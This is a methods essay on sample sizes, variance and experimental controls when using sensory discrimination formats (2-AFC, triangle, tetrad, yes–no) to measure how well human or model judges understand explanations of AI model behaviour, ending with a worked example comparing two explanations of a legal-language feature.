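The "exact" and "stable" columns use the definitions in sensR's *Sensory discrimination sample size calculation*. The exact number is the smallest that gives 80% power, and the stable number is the smallest for which every larger study also has at least 80% power. In R, the command `d.primeSS(1, target.power = 0.8, method = "triangle", statistic = "both.exact")` calculates both. Leaving out `target.power` gives the numbers for 90% power, the default.

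The same formula applies to yes–no trials if half the texts activate the feature and a guesser says yes half the time. An unbiased judge with a d′ of 1 judges 69% of texts correctly, so the study needs about 40 texts.

All these numbers are for independent judgments. Judgments by the same person usually aren't independent, so a study that collects several from each person needs more judgments in total.

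### Why the odd-one-out formats need so many

The triangle test needs about 12 times as many trials as 3-AFC, even with the same three texts. The reason lies in how the psychometric functions start. For small values of d′, the expected scores are approximately:

- 2-AFC: 1/2 + 0.28 d′
- 3-AFC: 1/3 + 0.28 d′
- Tetrad: 1/3 + 0.18 d′²
- Triangle: 1/3 + 0.092 d′²
- Duo–trio: 1/2 + 0.092 d′²

The forced-choice scores rise in a straight line from the guessing level. The other three start flat, because a small difference between the two kinds of item barely changes the distances the judge compares. Christensen notes that the slope of the triangle and duo–trio functions falls to zero as d′ approaches zero.

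Halving d′ therefore halves the gap in 2-AFC but cuts it to a quarter in the triangle test. As d′ approaches zero, halving it means 2-AFC needs 4 times as many trials and the triangle test 16 times as many. When d′ falls from 1 to 0.5, the factors are about 3.8 and 14. A researcher who expects an explanation to help only a little can't realistically use a triangle test, since few studies of explanations could collect 2,740 judgments on one question.

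The same factors explain the smaller differences in the table. For the same d′, the tetrad test's score rises twice as far above chance as the triangle test's, so it needs about a quarter of the trials. Scores in 2-AFC and 3-AFC rise at the same rate as d′ increases from zero, but lucky guesses make the 2-AFC score vary slightly more, so it needs more trials. Duo–trio needs more trials than the triangle test for the same reason.

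### When three more trials make a study worse

More trials don't always mean more power. In Christensen's example, a triangle test with a d′ of 0.9 has 80.2% power with 297 trials but 77.4% with 300.

The pass mark has to be a whole number of correct answers. In 297 trials it is 113, which a guesser would reach just under 5% of the time. In 300 trials, a guesser would reach 114 very slightly more than 5% of the time, so the pass mark rises to 115. The three extra trials give a judge with a d′ of 0.9 only 1.2 more correct answers on average, but the pass mark is two higher, so that judge is less likely to pass. The risk of a false positive also falls, to about 3.9%.

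In this example, power stays at or above 80% only from 318 trials onward. The zigzag is larger in small studies. For 2-AFC at a d′ of 1, 23 trials give 84% power, 25 give 77% and 26 give 85%. It is safest to plan for the number from which power stays at or above 80%, because some participants always drop out or fail the attention checks, and the final number of trials can't be known exactly in advance.

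Published tables can be slightly off for this kind of reason. A teaching script from the Technical University of Denmark recalculates one entry in the 2004 international standard for triangle tests. The standard lists 1,181 trials, but the exact answer is 1,178. This error is harmless, though a single line of code would avoid it.

In the script, DTU calls a duo–trio test with 100 people "not worth doing" at a d′ of 1, because it has less than a 50% chance of finding the difference.

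### How precisely a study measures d′

Scoring above the guessing level shows only that d′ is above zero. Measuring how well people understand an explanation requires estimating d′ with a reasonably small error, which usually takes more trials.

The error comes from the proportions of correct answers or of hits and false alarms. With n trials, an observed proportion varies around the true value p with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. A small change in the proportion changes z(p) by 1/φ(z(p)) times as much, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. So

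Var[z(p)] = p(1 − p) / [n φ(z(p))²]

In yes–no trials, d′ is z(H) − z(F). If half of the N texts activate the feature, each rate comes from N/2 trials, and the two variances add up:

Var(d′) = (2/N) × { H(1 − H)/φ(z(H))² + F(1 − F)/φ(z(F))² }

An unbiased judge with a d′ of 1 has a hit rate of 0.691 and a false alarm rate of 0.309. Each of the two terms is then 0.213/0.124 = 1.72, and the variance is 6.9/N.

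In 2-AFC, d′ is √2 × z(p). Multiplying by √2 doubles the variance, so

Var(d′) = 2p(1 − p) / [N φ(z(p))²]

With p at 0.760, this is (2 × 0.182/0.0965)/N, or 3.8/N. A 2-AFC trial therefore provides almost twice as much information as a yes–no trial.

The 23 trials that were enough to detect a d′ of 1 give a standard error of √(3.8/23), or 0.41. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2, which is almost no understanding, to 1.8, which is a very good grasp. Narrowing the interval to ±0.5 takes about 58 pairs in 2-AFC or 106 texts in yes–no trials.

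Triangle tests give wider intervals for the same number of trials. In DTU's main example, 45 of 100 people pick the odd sample. That is significantly better than guessing and corresponds to a d′ of 1.2, but the confidence interval runs from 0.43 to 1.74.

### Counting texts instead of trials

A 2-AFC trial is also twice as much work, because the judge reads two texts. If reading takes most of the time, it is fairer to compare formats by precision per text read. The table uses variances Bi and Kuesten calculated for results close to a d′ of 1, except for the unbiased yes–no value, which is derived above. Each variance is multiplied by the number of trials, so a lower number means a study needs fewer trials for the same precision.

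| Format | Variance × trials | Texts per trial | Variance × texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes–no, unbiased | 6.9 | 1 | 6.9 |
| 2-AFC | 3.8 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 3-AFC | 2.8 | 3 | 8.4 |
| Tetrad | 3.3 | 4 | 13.1 |
| Triangle | 9.9 | 3 | 29.6 |
| Duo–trio | 11.4 | 3 | 34.2 |

Yes–no and 2-AFC give nearly the same precision per text read. They are also nearly equal in the test against guessing, where 40 yes–no texts are equivalent to 21 pairs (42 texts). The choice between them therefore depends on how long judges take to answer relative to how long they take to read. If judges need 20 seconds to read a text and 5 seconds to answer, reaching a given precision takes almost exactly the same time in both formats. Yes–no is faster if the texts are longer, and 2-AFC is faster if the answers take longer.

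This comparison assumes an unbiased judge, so it understates how many yes–no trials a biased judge needs. When the criterion is extreme, one of the two rates is close to 0 or 1, where changing a few answers changes z a lot. At a d′ of 1, a criterion of 1 raises the variance from 6.9/N to 10.9/N. In one of Bi and Kuesten's examples, the variance is 9.1/N for a judge who says yes to 90% of the matching items and 61% of the others. The control group in Benk and Miller's word puzzles had an average criterion of 1.16, at which the variance would be 12.8/N, nearly twice the value for an unbiased judge.

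A preference for one position also increases the variance in 2-AFC, but by less. If a judge treats the left text as if it fitted one standard deviation better, the variance is 4.9/N instead of 3.8/N.

The odd-one-out formats are weak at detecting small differences but much less so at measuring large ones, so the ranking also changes when the task is easy. At a d′ of 2, judges get 92% of 2-AFC trials right, which leaves little room for a very good judge to score higher than a good one. The variance for 2-AFC rises to 6.7/N, while the triangle test's falls to 6.2/N and the tetrad test's to 2.9/N. Per text read, yes–no still has the lowest variance (9.1), but the tetrad test (11.7) now does better than 2-AFC (13.5).

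### Too few trials per judge

These variances are approximations for large samples. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, calculated the exact distribution for yes–no trials by listing every possible combination of hits and false alarms. With 64 trials of each kind and a d′ of 1, the approximate variance is 0.054 and the exact one is 0.056. With only 8 of each kind, the figures are 0.43 and 0.48.

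Small samples also shift the average measured d′. Miller replaced a count of zero with half a trial, and a perfect count with half a trial less than the total. With 8 trials of each kind, judges with a true d′ of 1 then average 1.10, and judges with a true d′ of 3 average only 2.64 because no one can score above 3.1. Discarding perfect scores instead lowers the average further for good judges, because it removes their best results.

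This can make two groups that understand an explanation equally well appear to differ. Miller simulated 5,000 experiments in which 40 people all had a d′ of 2.56. Half of them did 20 trials of each kind and the other half did 80. A t-test found the group with fewer trials significantly more sensitive in 8.8% of the experiments, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. The same can happen in a study that gives people more trials in one condition than in another. For analysing individual judges, Miller recommends at least 60 trials of each kind per person when d′ is at most 2, and 100 to 200 when it is between 2 and 3.

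Few people will read 120 passages about one feature, so most studies of explanations will have to estimate d′ for a group by regression and give every condition the same number of trials.

### What ratings add

Asking for confidence ratings makes yes–no trials more precise without giving participants more to read. Bi and Kuesten analyse 500 six-point ratings, half for each kind of item, which give a d′ of 0.92 with a variance of 0.0103, or about 5.2/N for N trials. If an unbiased judge answered only yes or no, the variance would be 6.8/N at the same d′, so collecting ratings improves precision as much as running about a third more trials. A finer scale couldn't add much more, because even exact measurements of the judge's impressions would leave a variance of about 4.4/N.

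The yes–no format becomes the most precise per text read when people answer with ratings. Ratings also reduce the harm from an extreme criterion, because responses further down the scale still differ between the two kinds of text.

Same–different trials are far less efficient. If the judge compares distances and uses the best possible threshold, the variance at a d′ of 1 is about 21/N, or 41 divided by the number of texts read. A poor threshold makes the variance much larger. In Bi and Kuesten's example of 200 pairs, the judge calls 79% of the different pairs "different" but also 73% of the same pairs. The variance of d′ is 0.27, or 54/N, so the estimate of 1.02 has a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 2.

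Having people rate how different the two items seem only partly makes up for the larger number of judgments the same-different format needs. Christensen and Brockhoff simulated a study with 100 same pairs, 100 different pairs and a four-point scale. At a d′ of 1, it detected the difference 58% of the time, less often than a 2-AFC study with 26 pairs would.

### Tasting experiments against the theory

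The calculations so far assume that d′ is the same in every format. But people have more to remember when a trial has more items, and tasters also tire. If the fourth sample of juice makes all four impressions less reliable, d′ will be lower in the tetrad test than in the triangle test, and the tetrad test may lose its advantage.

In *A large-scale experimental comparison of the tetrad and triangle tests in children*, Garcia, Ennis and Prinyawiwatkul (2012) looked for this loss by giving children both tests with the same samples. They found a smaller d′ in the tetrad test, but the loss was too small to eliminate the test's advantage.

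The tetrad test needs fewer judgments than the triangle test unless judges' d′ is much lower in the tetrad test. Suppose judges have a d′ of 1.5 in the triangle test, so that a study needs about 48 triangles for 80% power. If their d′ is the same in the tetrad test, about 15 tetrads are enough. If it falls to 1, the study needs 56 tetrads, which is more than the number of triangles.

Garcia and colleagues applied the guideline that the tetrad test remains more powerful than the triangle test as long as its d′ is more than two thirds of the triangle test's. This rule follows from the psychometric functions. Both tests have a guessing level of 1/3, so the one with the higher expected score has more power, and the tetrad test reaches the same score with a smaller d′. For very small differences, the scores are equal when the tetrad's d′ is 0.71 times the triangle's. This ratio falls to 0.70 when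 the triangle's d′ is 1 and to 0.67 when it is 3.

A smaller trial, described in Campden BRI's *Discrimination methods* (2018), found no obvious differences between the two tests when 29 people used them on biscuits, a ready meal, juice and soup. But at a d′ of 1, the theory predicts scores of 42% and 49%. With 29 people, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 13 percentage points, so a 7-point advantage would have been too small to detect for any one food.

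Hautus, van Hout and colleagues (2022), in *The observed variance of dʹ estimates*, compared the precision of the triangle test, the tetrad test and a version of 2-AFC in which judges first taste a reminder of the weaker sample. Seven judges tasted water with different amounts of orange essence, and the researchers measured how much each judge's d′ varied instead of deriving the variance from the binomial distribution. The average d′ didn't differ significantly between the three tests. For the hardest comparison, d′ varied less in 2-AFC than in either of the other tests. At medium difficulty, it varied less in 2-AFC than in the triangle test, and for the easiest comparison there was no difference in variance.

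This roughly matches the slopes, which predict that the odd-one-out formats do worst when the items are nearly alike and catch up as d′ grows. Seven judges are too few to confirm the exact variances.

*Reconsidering the Specified Tetrad Test* (Garcia, Ennis and Prinyawiwatkul, 2013) reports a large comparison in which d′ was significantly higher in the specified tetrad test than in 2-AFC. In this tetrad test, people are told the property and pick the two strongest of four samples. If the study's estimates held for people in general, one such tetrad would be more powerful than two 2-AFC trials, which use the same number of samples. This result goes against the standard advice. Ennis and Jesionka had argued that nobody should use the test, because its theoretical advantage over 2-AFC is only slight per trial and noise from the extra samples would wipe it out. At a d′ of 1, Bi and Kuesten's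 variances make the tetrad about 12% less precise per item.

They ask for further research before anyone draws that conclusion, which is reasonable because the result is surprising and comes from a single experiment. But the experiment does show that more items can help judges as well as tire them, perhaps because seeing two examples of each kind gives judges a better idea of how the kinds differ.

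### Four long passages

The two-thirds rule for tasting may not carry over to reading and needs to be checked, because some causes of lost sensitivity don't apply to text. Reading a passage doesn't dull the palate, and if all four passages are on the screen together, the judge can reread the first after reading the fourth.

Other reasons probably get stronger with text. Sorting four sips by sweetness means remembering four impressions of one quality, while sorting four 200-word passages means keeping track of subject, style and wording in each, since any of them might be the basis for the pairs. For d′ to fall to two thirds of its triangle-test value, the impressions would have to vary one and a half times as much in the tetrad test as in the triangle test. That seems unlikely for single sentences but quite possible for full pages.

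The rule also compares the formats by number of trials, but a tetrad takes a third more reading than a triangle. If the researcher pays for reading time, the tetrad test has to reach the same power with three quarters as many trials as the triangle test. This raises the break-even ratio from about 0.70 to 0.76.

A pilot study can show which test has more power for a particular set of texts without estimating d′. Both tests have the same guessing level, so the researcher only has to compare the percentages of correct answers. If the percentage is clearly higher for the tetrad test, that test has more power per trial.

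In theory, three-alternative forced choice (3-AFC) needs only 16 trials, compared with 21 for two-alternative forced choice (2-AFC), but participants have to read 48 texts instead of 42. With long passages, the extra reading outweighs the benefit of fewer trials, even if the third option doesn't confuse anyone.

### Showing that an explanation adds nothing

To support a claim that an explanation makes no difference, for instance because people do just as well without it, a researcher can use an *equivalence test*, which food scientists call a similarity test. A nonsignificant result doesn't support the claim, since a small study will rarely find anything significant. For an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The test then assumes that the true difference is at least that large, and the data have to show that it is smaller.

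The meaning of the result depends on the limit chosen. In Christensen's example of 100 duo–trio trials, the researcher wants to show that people can tell the items apart less than a third of the time. Allowing for correct guesses, that means an expected score below 66.7%, and 58 or fewer correct answers count as proof of similarity. The test shows similarity 96% of the time if the items are indistinguishable, but only 38% of the time if people can tell them apart a fifth of the time.

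A score of 66.7% in the duo–trio test corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, which is a lenient limit. Judges with a d′ of 1 would be classed as unable to tell the difference in about half of such studies, even though they would get 76% right in 2-AFC. Setting the limit as a d′ avoids overlooking a large difference because the format is insensitive.

To show with 80% power that d′ is below 0.5 when it is really zero, a researcher needs about 77 trials of 2-AFC but roughly 2,770 triangle trials. A stricter limit requires more trials, with a limit of 0.3 taking about 215 trials of 2-AFC.

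The claim that an explanation *adds* nothing involves two values of d′, one from judges who saw it and one from judges who didn't. Bi and Kuesten's method is to run two one-sided tests, one against each end of the range of negligible differences. With D for the difference between the two values, L for the limit, and V₁ and V₂ for their variances, the researcher calculates

z₁ = (D + L)/√(V₁ + V₂)

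z₂ = (D − L)/√(V₁ + V₂)

The two conditions count as equivalent if z₁ is above 1.645 and z₂ is below −1.645. In Bi and Kuesten's example, the d′ values are 2.49 and 2.08 and the limit is 1. The difference of 0.41 is well inside the limit, but z₁ is 3.82 and z₂ is −1.63, so the test narrowly fails to show equivalence.

The same test can be done by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −L and L. Suppose L is 0.5, and judges get 76% of 2-AFC trials right with the explanation and 72% without it. The difference in d′ is 0.17, but whether its interval falls within the limits depends on the number of trials.

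| Trials in each condition | 90% interval for the difference in d′ | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.72 to 1.07 | Too few trials to say anything |
| 100 | −0.27 to 0.62 | The explanation might help noticeably |
| 400 | −0.05 to 0.40 | Any benefit is below the limit |

None of these three studies finds a significant difference, but only the last supports the claim that the explanation adds almost nothing. According to StatTools' *Equivalence Explained and Sample Size Tables*, an interval that crosses both limits, as in the first row, indicates that the study was too small. If there is truly no difference and d′ is around 1, a study with separate groups of judges needs about 260 trials of 2-AFC per group to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.5. Halving the limit quadruples the number of trials needed.

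Researchers should set the limit before they see the data, because afterward they can always find one that the result satisfies. There is no standard limit for explanations. If a judge starts at a d′ of 1, a rise of 0.5 would increase their 2-AFC accuracy from 76% to 86%, and many people would call an explanation that did this useful.

Christensen cautions that the ordinary binomial test may make it too easy to conclude similarity if some judges are much better than others, and that the test concerns the average, not individuals. Suppose an explanation gives a fifth of its readers a d′ of 2 and leaves the rest guessing. The group would score 58% in 2-AFC, which converts to a d′ of 0.3. In a large study with a limit of 0.5, researchers would conclude that the explanation is useless, even though one reader in five understood it well.

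## Checking that the score came from the explanation

A judge with a d′ of 2 can tell the items apart, but may not have used the explanation to do so. The table lists other ways to get a high score and a control that detects each one.

| What else could produce the score | Control |
|---|---|
| The judge's own beliefs match the model's answers | A group that sees no explanation, and items where the model does something unexpected |
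| The explanation's wording contains the answer | Some trials with the explanation hidden, or another model's explanation |
| The wrong options are too easy | Wrong options that resemble the right one |
| The judge got better with practice | A random order of conditions, or separate groups |
| Any text or highlighting would have helped | A sham explanation |

### When the judge already agrees with the model

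If no animals can fly and all birds are animals, then no birds can fly. This argument is valid, but people reject it more often than the same argument about cats, because they know that birds fly. Psychologists call this *belief bias*. In a study of explanations, a judge with this bias gives their own answer to the question and assumes the model would agree.

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested this with two models that answer a question by picking words from a passage. One got about 75% of the questions right. They trained the other to find the last word of the question and pick the first place it appears in the passage, which was right about 15% of the time.

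The 123 participants marked the words they expected the model to pick, then saw what it had picked. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the ten most influential words highlighted, as calculated by either gradients or integrated gradients.

| Model | Explanation | Matched the model's answer | Matched the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | None | 45% | 46% |
| Good | Gradients | 79% | 81% |
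| Good | Integrated gradients | 84% | 88% |
| Odd rule | None | 16% | 48% |
| Odd rule | Gradients | 69% | 6% |
| Odd rule | Integrated gradients | 58% | 22% |

Without an explanation, people gave the true answer three times as often as the odd model's answer. Seeing the model's answer after every question didn't teach them the rule.

With the good model, the highlights helped people predict its answers, but they helped people answer the question themselves just as much. People may have used them only to find the right answer. The odd model gives clearer evidence, because its highlights led people away from the correct answer and towards the model's.

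González and colleagues also found that integrated gradients did better with the good model and gradients with the odd one, so a study that used only a good model could recommend the wrong method. The 11-point lead for gradients was statistically significant. The 5-point lead for integrated gradients is less certain, because each condition had only about 10 people and 200 usable predictions, which gives a standard error of about 4 points even if the predictions were independent.

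To make the model depart from people's expectations, González and colleagues also used passages with added sentences that mislead models but not people. For the same purpose, other researchers have used imaginary subjects, such as medicines for aliens, about which nobody has prior beliefs.

### Answers in the explanation

People may have predicted the odd model's answers without learning its rule. If the highlights included the word the model picked, people only had to copy a highlighted word. Hase and Bansal avoided this by hiding the explanations during the test. González and colleagues object that hiding them makes the model too hard to learn, so people rely on their own beliefs instead. A study can test people both ways by showing explanations in most trials and hiding them in a final block.

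Written explanations can give away answers too. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, GPT-5-mini predicted how other models would answer questions about a passage. One question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and GPT-5-mini first predicted that the model would answer "1890". After reading in the model's reasoning that the passage didn't mention this office, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. GPT-5-mini had learned a fact about the passage rather than how the model works.

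Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers, to see how much of the benefit was specific to the model that wrote the reasoning. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 percentage points and predictions of other models' answers by 18.2, so about three quarters of the benefit carried over to other models. Some of that may reflect tendencies the models share, but without this control, researchers would have credited the full 24.0 points to understanding Llama 3.

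The model's original answer can also help a judge predict the next one. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that would help another model predict their answers to changed questions. Predictions improved on four datasets, but on two of them the gain came from the models' answers, because predictions also improved when the predicting model saw only the answers. The trained models had become more consistent, which made them easier to predict without any explanation.

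A sham explanation tests whether the content of the real one matters. It should have the same length and style as the real one, since Eiband and colleagues found that even empty reasons can make people feel they understand. If judges do equally well with both, the benefit came from something other than the content, such as spending more time on each item.

### Wrong options that are too easy

In their second experiment, González and colleagues showed people highlights from two models side by side and asked which model would do better in general. This is a 2-AFC task, so the scores convert directly to d′.

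| Comparison | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Good model and odd model | 89% (d′ = 1.73) | 95% (d′ = 2.33) |
| Good model and mediocre model | 85% (d′ = 1.47) | 52% (d′ = 0.07) |

Both methods worked well in the easy comparison. In the harder one, people who saw integrated gradients were practically guessing, and in half of their comments they complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. The easy comparison alone would not have revealed this, just as the Tübingen researchers would have overestimated people's understanding of image units if they had used only the most extreme photographs.

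### Practice and the Hong and Roth experiment

Practice also affects scores, and it may affect some conditions more than others. In González and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw explanations improved after about 15 questions, while those without explanations didn't. The researchers discarded everyone's first 15 answers, so their results describe people who had time to get used to the explanations.

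Practice is harder to rule out when everyone works without explanations first. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth used seven changed versions of each of 50 yes–no questions that GPT-4 had answered. Language models wrote three of the versions freely, and the other four each followed a fixed rule, such as replacing "a car" with "a sports car" or "all birds" with "some birds".

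The 28 participants, all students, saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and a changed question. They predicted GPT-4's new answer, rated their confidence and wrote down their reason. In a second phase, they repeated the task with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. The right-hand column shows the approximate accuracy of always predicting that the model would repeat its first answer, calculated from the full set of questions.

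| Change to the question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Always repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | 50% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 48% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 48% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% | 47% |
| Word replaced | 76% | 80% | 60% |
| Quantity changed | 82% | 84% | 60% |
| Background added | 76% | 82% | 65% |

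The largest gain, 6 points, is about the standard error for a single type of question. Overall accuracy rose by only 2 points, and practice could explain that rise and some of the large rise in confidence. Assigning people at random to see explanations in the first or second phase would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the explanations.

The participants' written reasons show when explanations helped. People did well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question, but struggled when the question changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Some explanations misled them. One participant changed a correct prediction about police officers to a wrong one after reading a comparison between mail carriers and people with more dangerous jobs.

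### Repeating the first answer

Many participants expected the model to repeat its first answer, which Hong and Roth call *anchoring*. The instructions may have encouraged this by listing "same conditions, same answer" as a typical line of reasoning.

Hong and Roth measured anchoring, the share of predictions that matched the model's first answer, only for two model judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1. They also measured it separately for cases where that first answer was wrong. On the questions written by language models, GPT-4's justifications made the judges repeat its wrong answers less often, by 24 to 30 points. The judge's task is to predict the model, so if GPT-4 sticks to its mistake, repeating the wrong answer is the correct prediction. Hong and Roth nevertheless regard the reduction as a useful correction.

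Signal detection theory separates anchoring from understanding. A prediction that the model will give the same answer counts as a "yes". The hit rate, H, is the share of "same" predictions when the model repeated its answer, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share when it changed its answer. The usual formulas use H and F to calculate d′, which measures how well the judge tells the two cases apart, and c, which measures the judge's bias toward one prediction. A negative c means that the judge is anchored.

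Suppose the model repeats its answer half the time. The last two rows show two ways an explanation could reduce the share of "same" predictions from 75% to 62%.

| Judge | H | F | All "same" predictions | Correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 89% | 60% | 75% | 65% | 1.0 | −0.75 |
| Explanation reduces anchoring | 80% | 44% | 62% | 68% | 1.0 | −0.35 |
| Explanation improves understanding | 98% | 26% | 62% | 86% | 2.8 | −0.75 |

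You can't distinguish these cases by the share of repeated answers. In the second row, the judge has become more willing to predict a change but is no better at knowing when one will happen, so the small gain in accuracy comes entirely from the better criterion.

### Programs that choose between two images

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use model judges instead. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) automated the Tübingen 2-AFC task, for which the largest human experiment had cost $12,000. Given two new images, their program chose the one that most closely resembled any of nine images that strongly activated a unit.

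The program matched people's choices best in the early layers of a network, where the area under the ROC curve reached 0.71 (a d′ of only 0.78). Agreement was worse in later layers, perhaps because these respond to kinds of object that can look very different from one another.

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel) later introduced an automated score that correlates well with the human results. Charts in the Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* show that the score also reproduces people's ranking of whole networks.

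A program can be a poor substitute for people if it does the task better than they do. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports correlations above 0.74 between its automatic measures and people's judgments, and that the measures often outperformed the participants. This helps when looking for patterns in a network, but in a study of understanding it could give high scores to explanations that people can't use.

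A program can also miss differences that matter to people. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), people and an image classifier were tested on pictures partly masked according to three explanation methods. People's accuracy gave a clear ranking of the methods, but the classifier's accuracy didn't.

### Model judges that bypass the explanation

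Language models' own beliefs affect their predictions in a simulation task. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of classifiers for tasks such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative or matching short biographies to professions. The classifiers were wrong on half of the test items, so a judge that always predicted the true label would score 50%.

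On several datasets, judges scored above 70% after seeing only a description of the task and the names of the classes. Because the classifier was wrong on half the items, even a judge that matched it on every correct classification had to make the same mistake on 40% of its errors to reach 70%. Balancing right and wrong classifications is therefore not enough to remove the effect of prior beliefs, and the study still needs a group without explanations.

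Adding explanations changed few predictions. In one test with the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, a good method described the dentist class with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". A poor method produced "scholarship" and "professor", which counted as evidence against the class. The judges' average score was 71.2% with either method. Telling the judges explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

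Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" stops judges from relying on what they know about the names, but the explanation can then reveal what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues tested a baseline whose entire explanation of a class was its real name, such as "surgeon" for Class_0. This baseline beat every real method they tested, although it contained no information about how the classifier recognizes surgeons. They recommend including such a baseline whenever a study hides the class names.

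The results don't prove that the judges ignored the explanations. The gains were clearest when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, so explanations may matter more when a judge knows too little to decide without them. The judges were also small models (up to 15 billion parameters) that answered without reasoning first. Stronger models might make better use of explanations, but they also know more about the task and might need them less.

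### Helping weak judges and misleading strong ones

The same explanation can help one judge and harm another. In *Would this change your answer?*, an automated system looked for odd behaviour in language models and edited their prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error rate fell to 1 in 30.

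These experiments provided the correct answers for the judges' task, which was to read a conversation and predict whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. The researchers trained two models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to five judges ranging from the small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. They compared each judge's predictions with those it made from the conversation alone.

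The explanations didn't help before training, but afterward they helped the weakest judges and misled the strongest. The strongest judges already predicted well from the conversation, so explanations that were often wrong could lower their accuracy more. A researcher who had used only one judge could have concluded that the explanations were useful or that they were harmful, depending on the judge.

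It isn't clear which of these judges people would resemble, and people differed from models in Hong and Roth's results. Explanations raised accuracy by about 31 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1, but only 2 for people. GPT-3.5's predictions matched people's about 60% of the time, and GPT-4.1's about 57%. Unrelated yes–no answers, evenly split, would match 50% of the time.

Part of this gap comes from the format. People had to answer every question, but the models could decline, and Hong and Roth counted that as an error. In one condition, GPT-4.1 answered 77% of the questions when it had no explanations and 92% when it had them. Its overall accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 86% to 88%. Much of the overall gain came from declining less often. If the model had tossed a coin instead of declining, its overall accuracy would have risen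 by about 7 points instead of 15.

Model judges can have extreme criteria even when they have to answer. *Would this change your answer?* also tested whether models could predict if removing a hint from a question would change their answer. Before training, the small model Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time and a much larger Qwen model almost never did, so both were close to 50% correct. After training, the larger model had 45% hits and 1% false alarms on exam questions, which is 72% correct. When Opus 4.8 predicted the larger model's behavior, it had 62% hits and 3% false alarms, or about 80% correct. Both sets of predictions have a d′ of about 2.2, so the difference in accuracy came from the criterion.

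### When a model judge can replace people

If a model will use the explanation, for example to monitor another AI system, that model is the right judge, and people aren't needed. A model judge can also be used to test the trials before people see them. If it scores well without the explanation, the trials are probably too easy or give away the answer.

When a claim is about people, a model judge can safely do a first sort of a large set of explanations if its scores rank them roughly as people's scores do. Human and model scores were highly correlated in intruder detection, which supports this use, at least for the kind of feature tested. But the model's d′ can still be a poor estimate of people's d′ even when the rankings are similar.

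Before using a model judge to test whether an explanation helps people, researchers should check that explanations improve the model's scores as much as they improve people's. The model and the people should do the same trials in the same format, with real explanations, sham explanations and no explanation. A model could score the same as people when neither has an explanation and still respond quite differently to one. In 2-AFC with a d′ of about 1, estimating people's gain from an explanation to within ±0.5 in d′ takes about 116 independent judgments in each of the two conditions being compared.

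Raw agreement is a poor test, because two judges who each say yes 80% of the time will agree on 68% of items by chance. Even a perfect substitute for people wouldn't correlate perfectly with human scores, because those scores contain error. In the largest Tübingen experiment, 30 people judged each unit, so the measured score for a unit with a true score of 80% has a standard error of 7 points.

The check applies only to the kinds of item, explanation and judge it included. Klindt and colleagues' program worked better for early layers than for later ones, and the trained explanations had opposite effects on weak and strong judges. Researchers who switch to a newer model as the judge therefore need to repeat the comparison with people, even if the newer model is better at the task.

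## A worked study comparing two explanations

Suppose a researcher has two explanations of the legal-language feature and wants to know which people understand better. Explanation A is "legal language, as in contracts and statutes", and explanation B is "formal statements of rules and duties". The study and its results are invented, but a real study would need the same calculations.

### Choosing the format

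The choice of format depends on whether anyone can name the property, whether the criterion itself matters, and how long each item is. Both explanations name a property, so there is no reason to use an odd-one-out task, which has low power.

The researcher only wants to know how well people can tell the texts apart, so 2-AFC is simpler. The texts are about 30 words long, so two fit easily on a screen. With 300-word texts, yes–no trials would be the better choice. The researcher should also choose yes–no trials, with confidence ratings, if people were going to use the explanation to flag texts one at a time. The criterion would then matter, because an explanation that made people flag too many texts would cause trouble even if their d′ was high.

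Each question shows the explanation and two texts, one of which activates the feature. Some of the wrong texts are news reports about trials, which readers of A may choose by mistake. Others are safety instructions such as "Workers must wear gloves at all times", which readers of B may choose by mistake.

Each person reads only one explanation, because anyone who read A first would still remember it when reading B. A study of many features could instead give each person A for half of the features and B for the rest, so that differences in general ability cancel out. A full study would also include groups that get a sham explanation or none at all, but the numbers below cover only A and B.

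### From d′ to a number of trials

The researcher wants to be able to detect the difference between a d′ of 1.0 and a d′ of 0.6, which in 2-AFC means 76% against 66% correct. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of independent trials in each group is

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected scores. With the unrounded scores of 0.760 and 0.664, this comes to 346 trials. Showing that a d′ of 1 is above zero takes only about 21, because the guessing level is known exactly and is much further from 76%.

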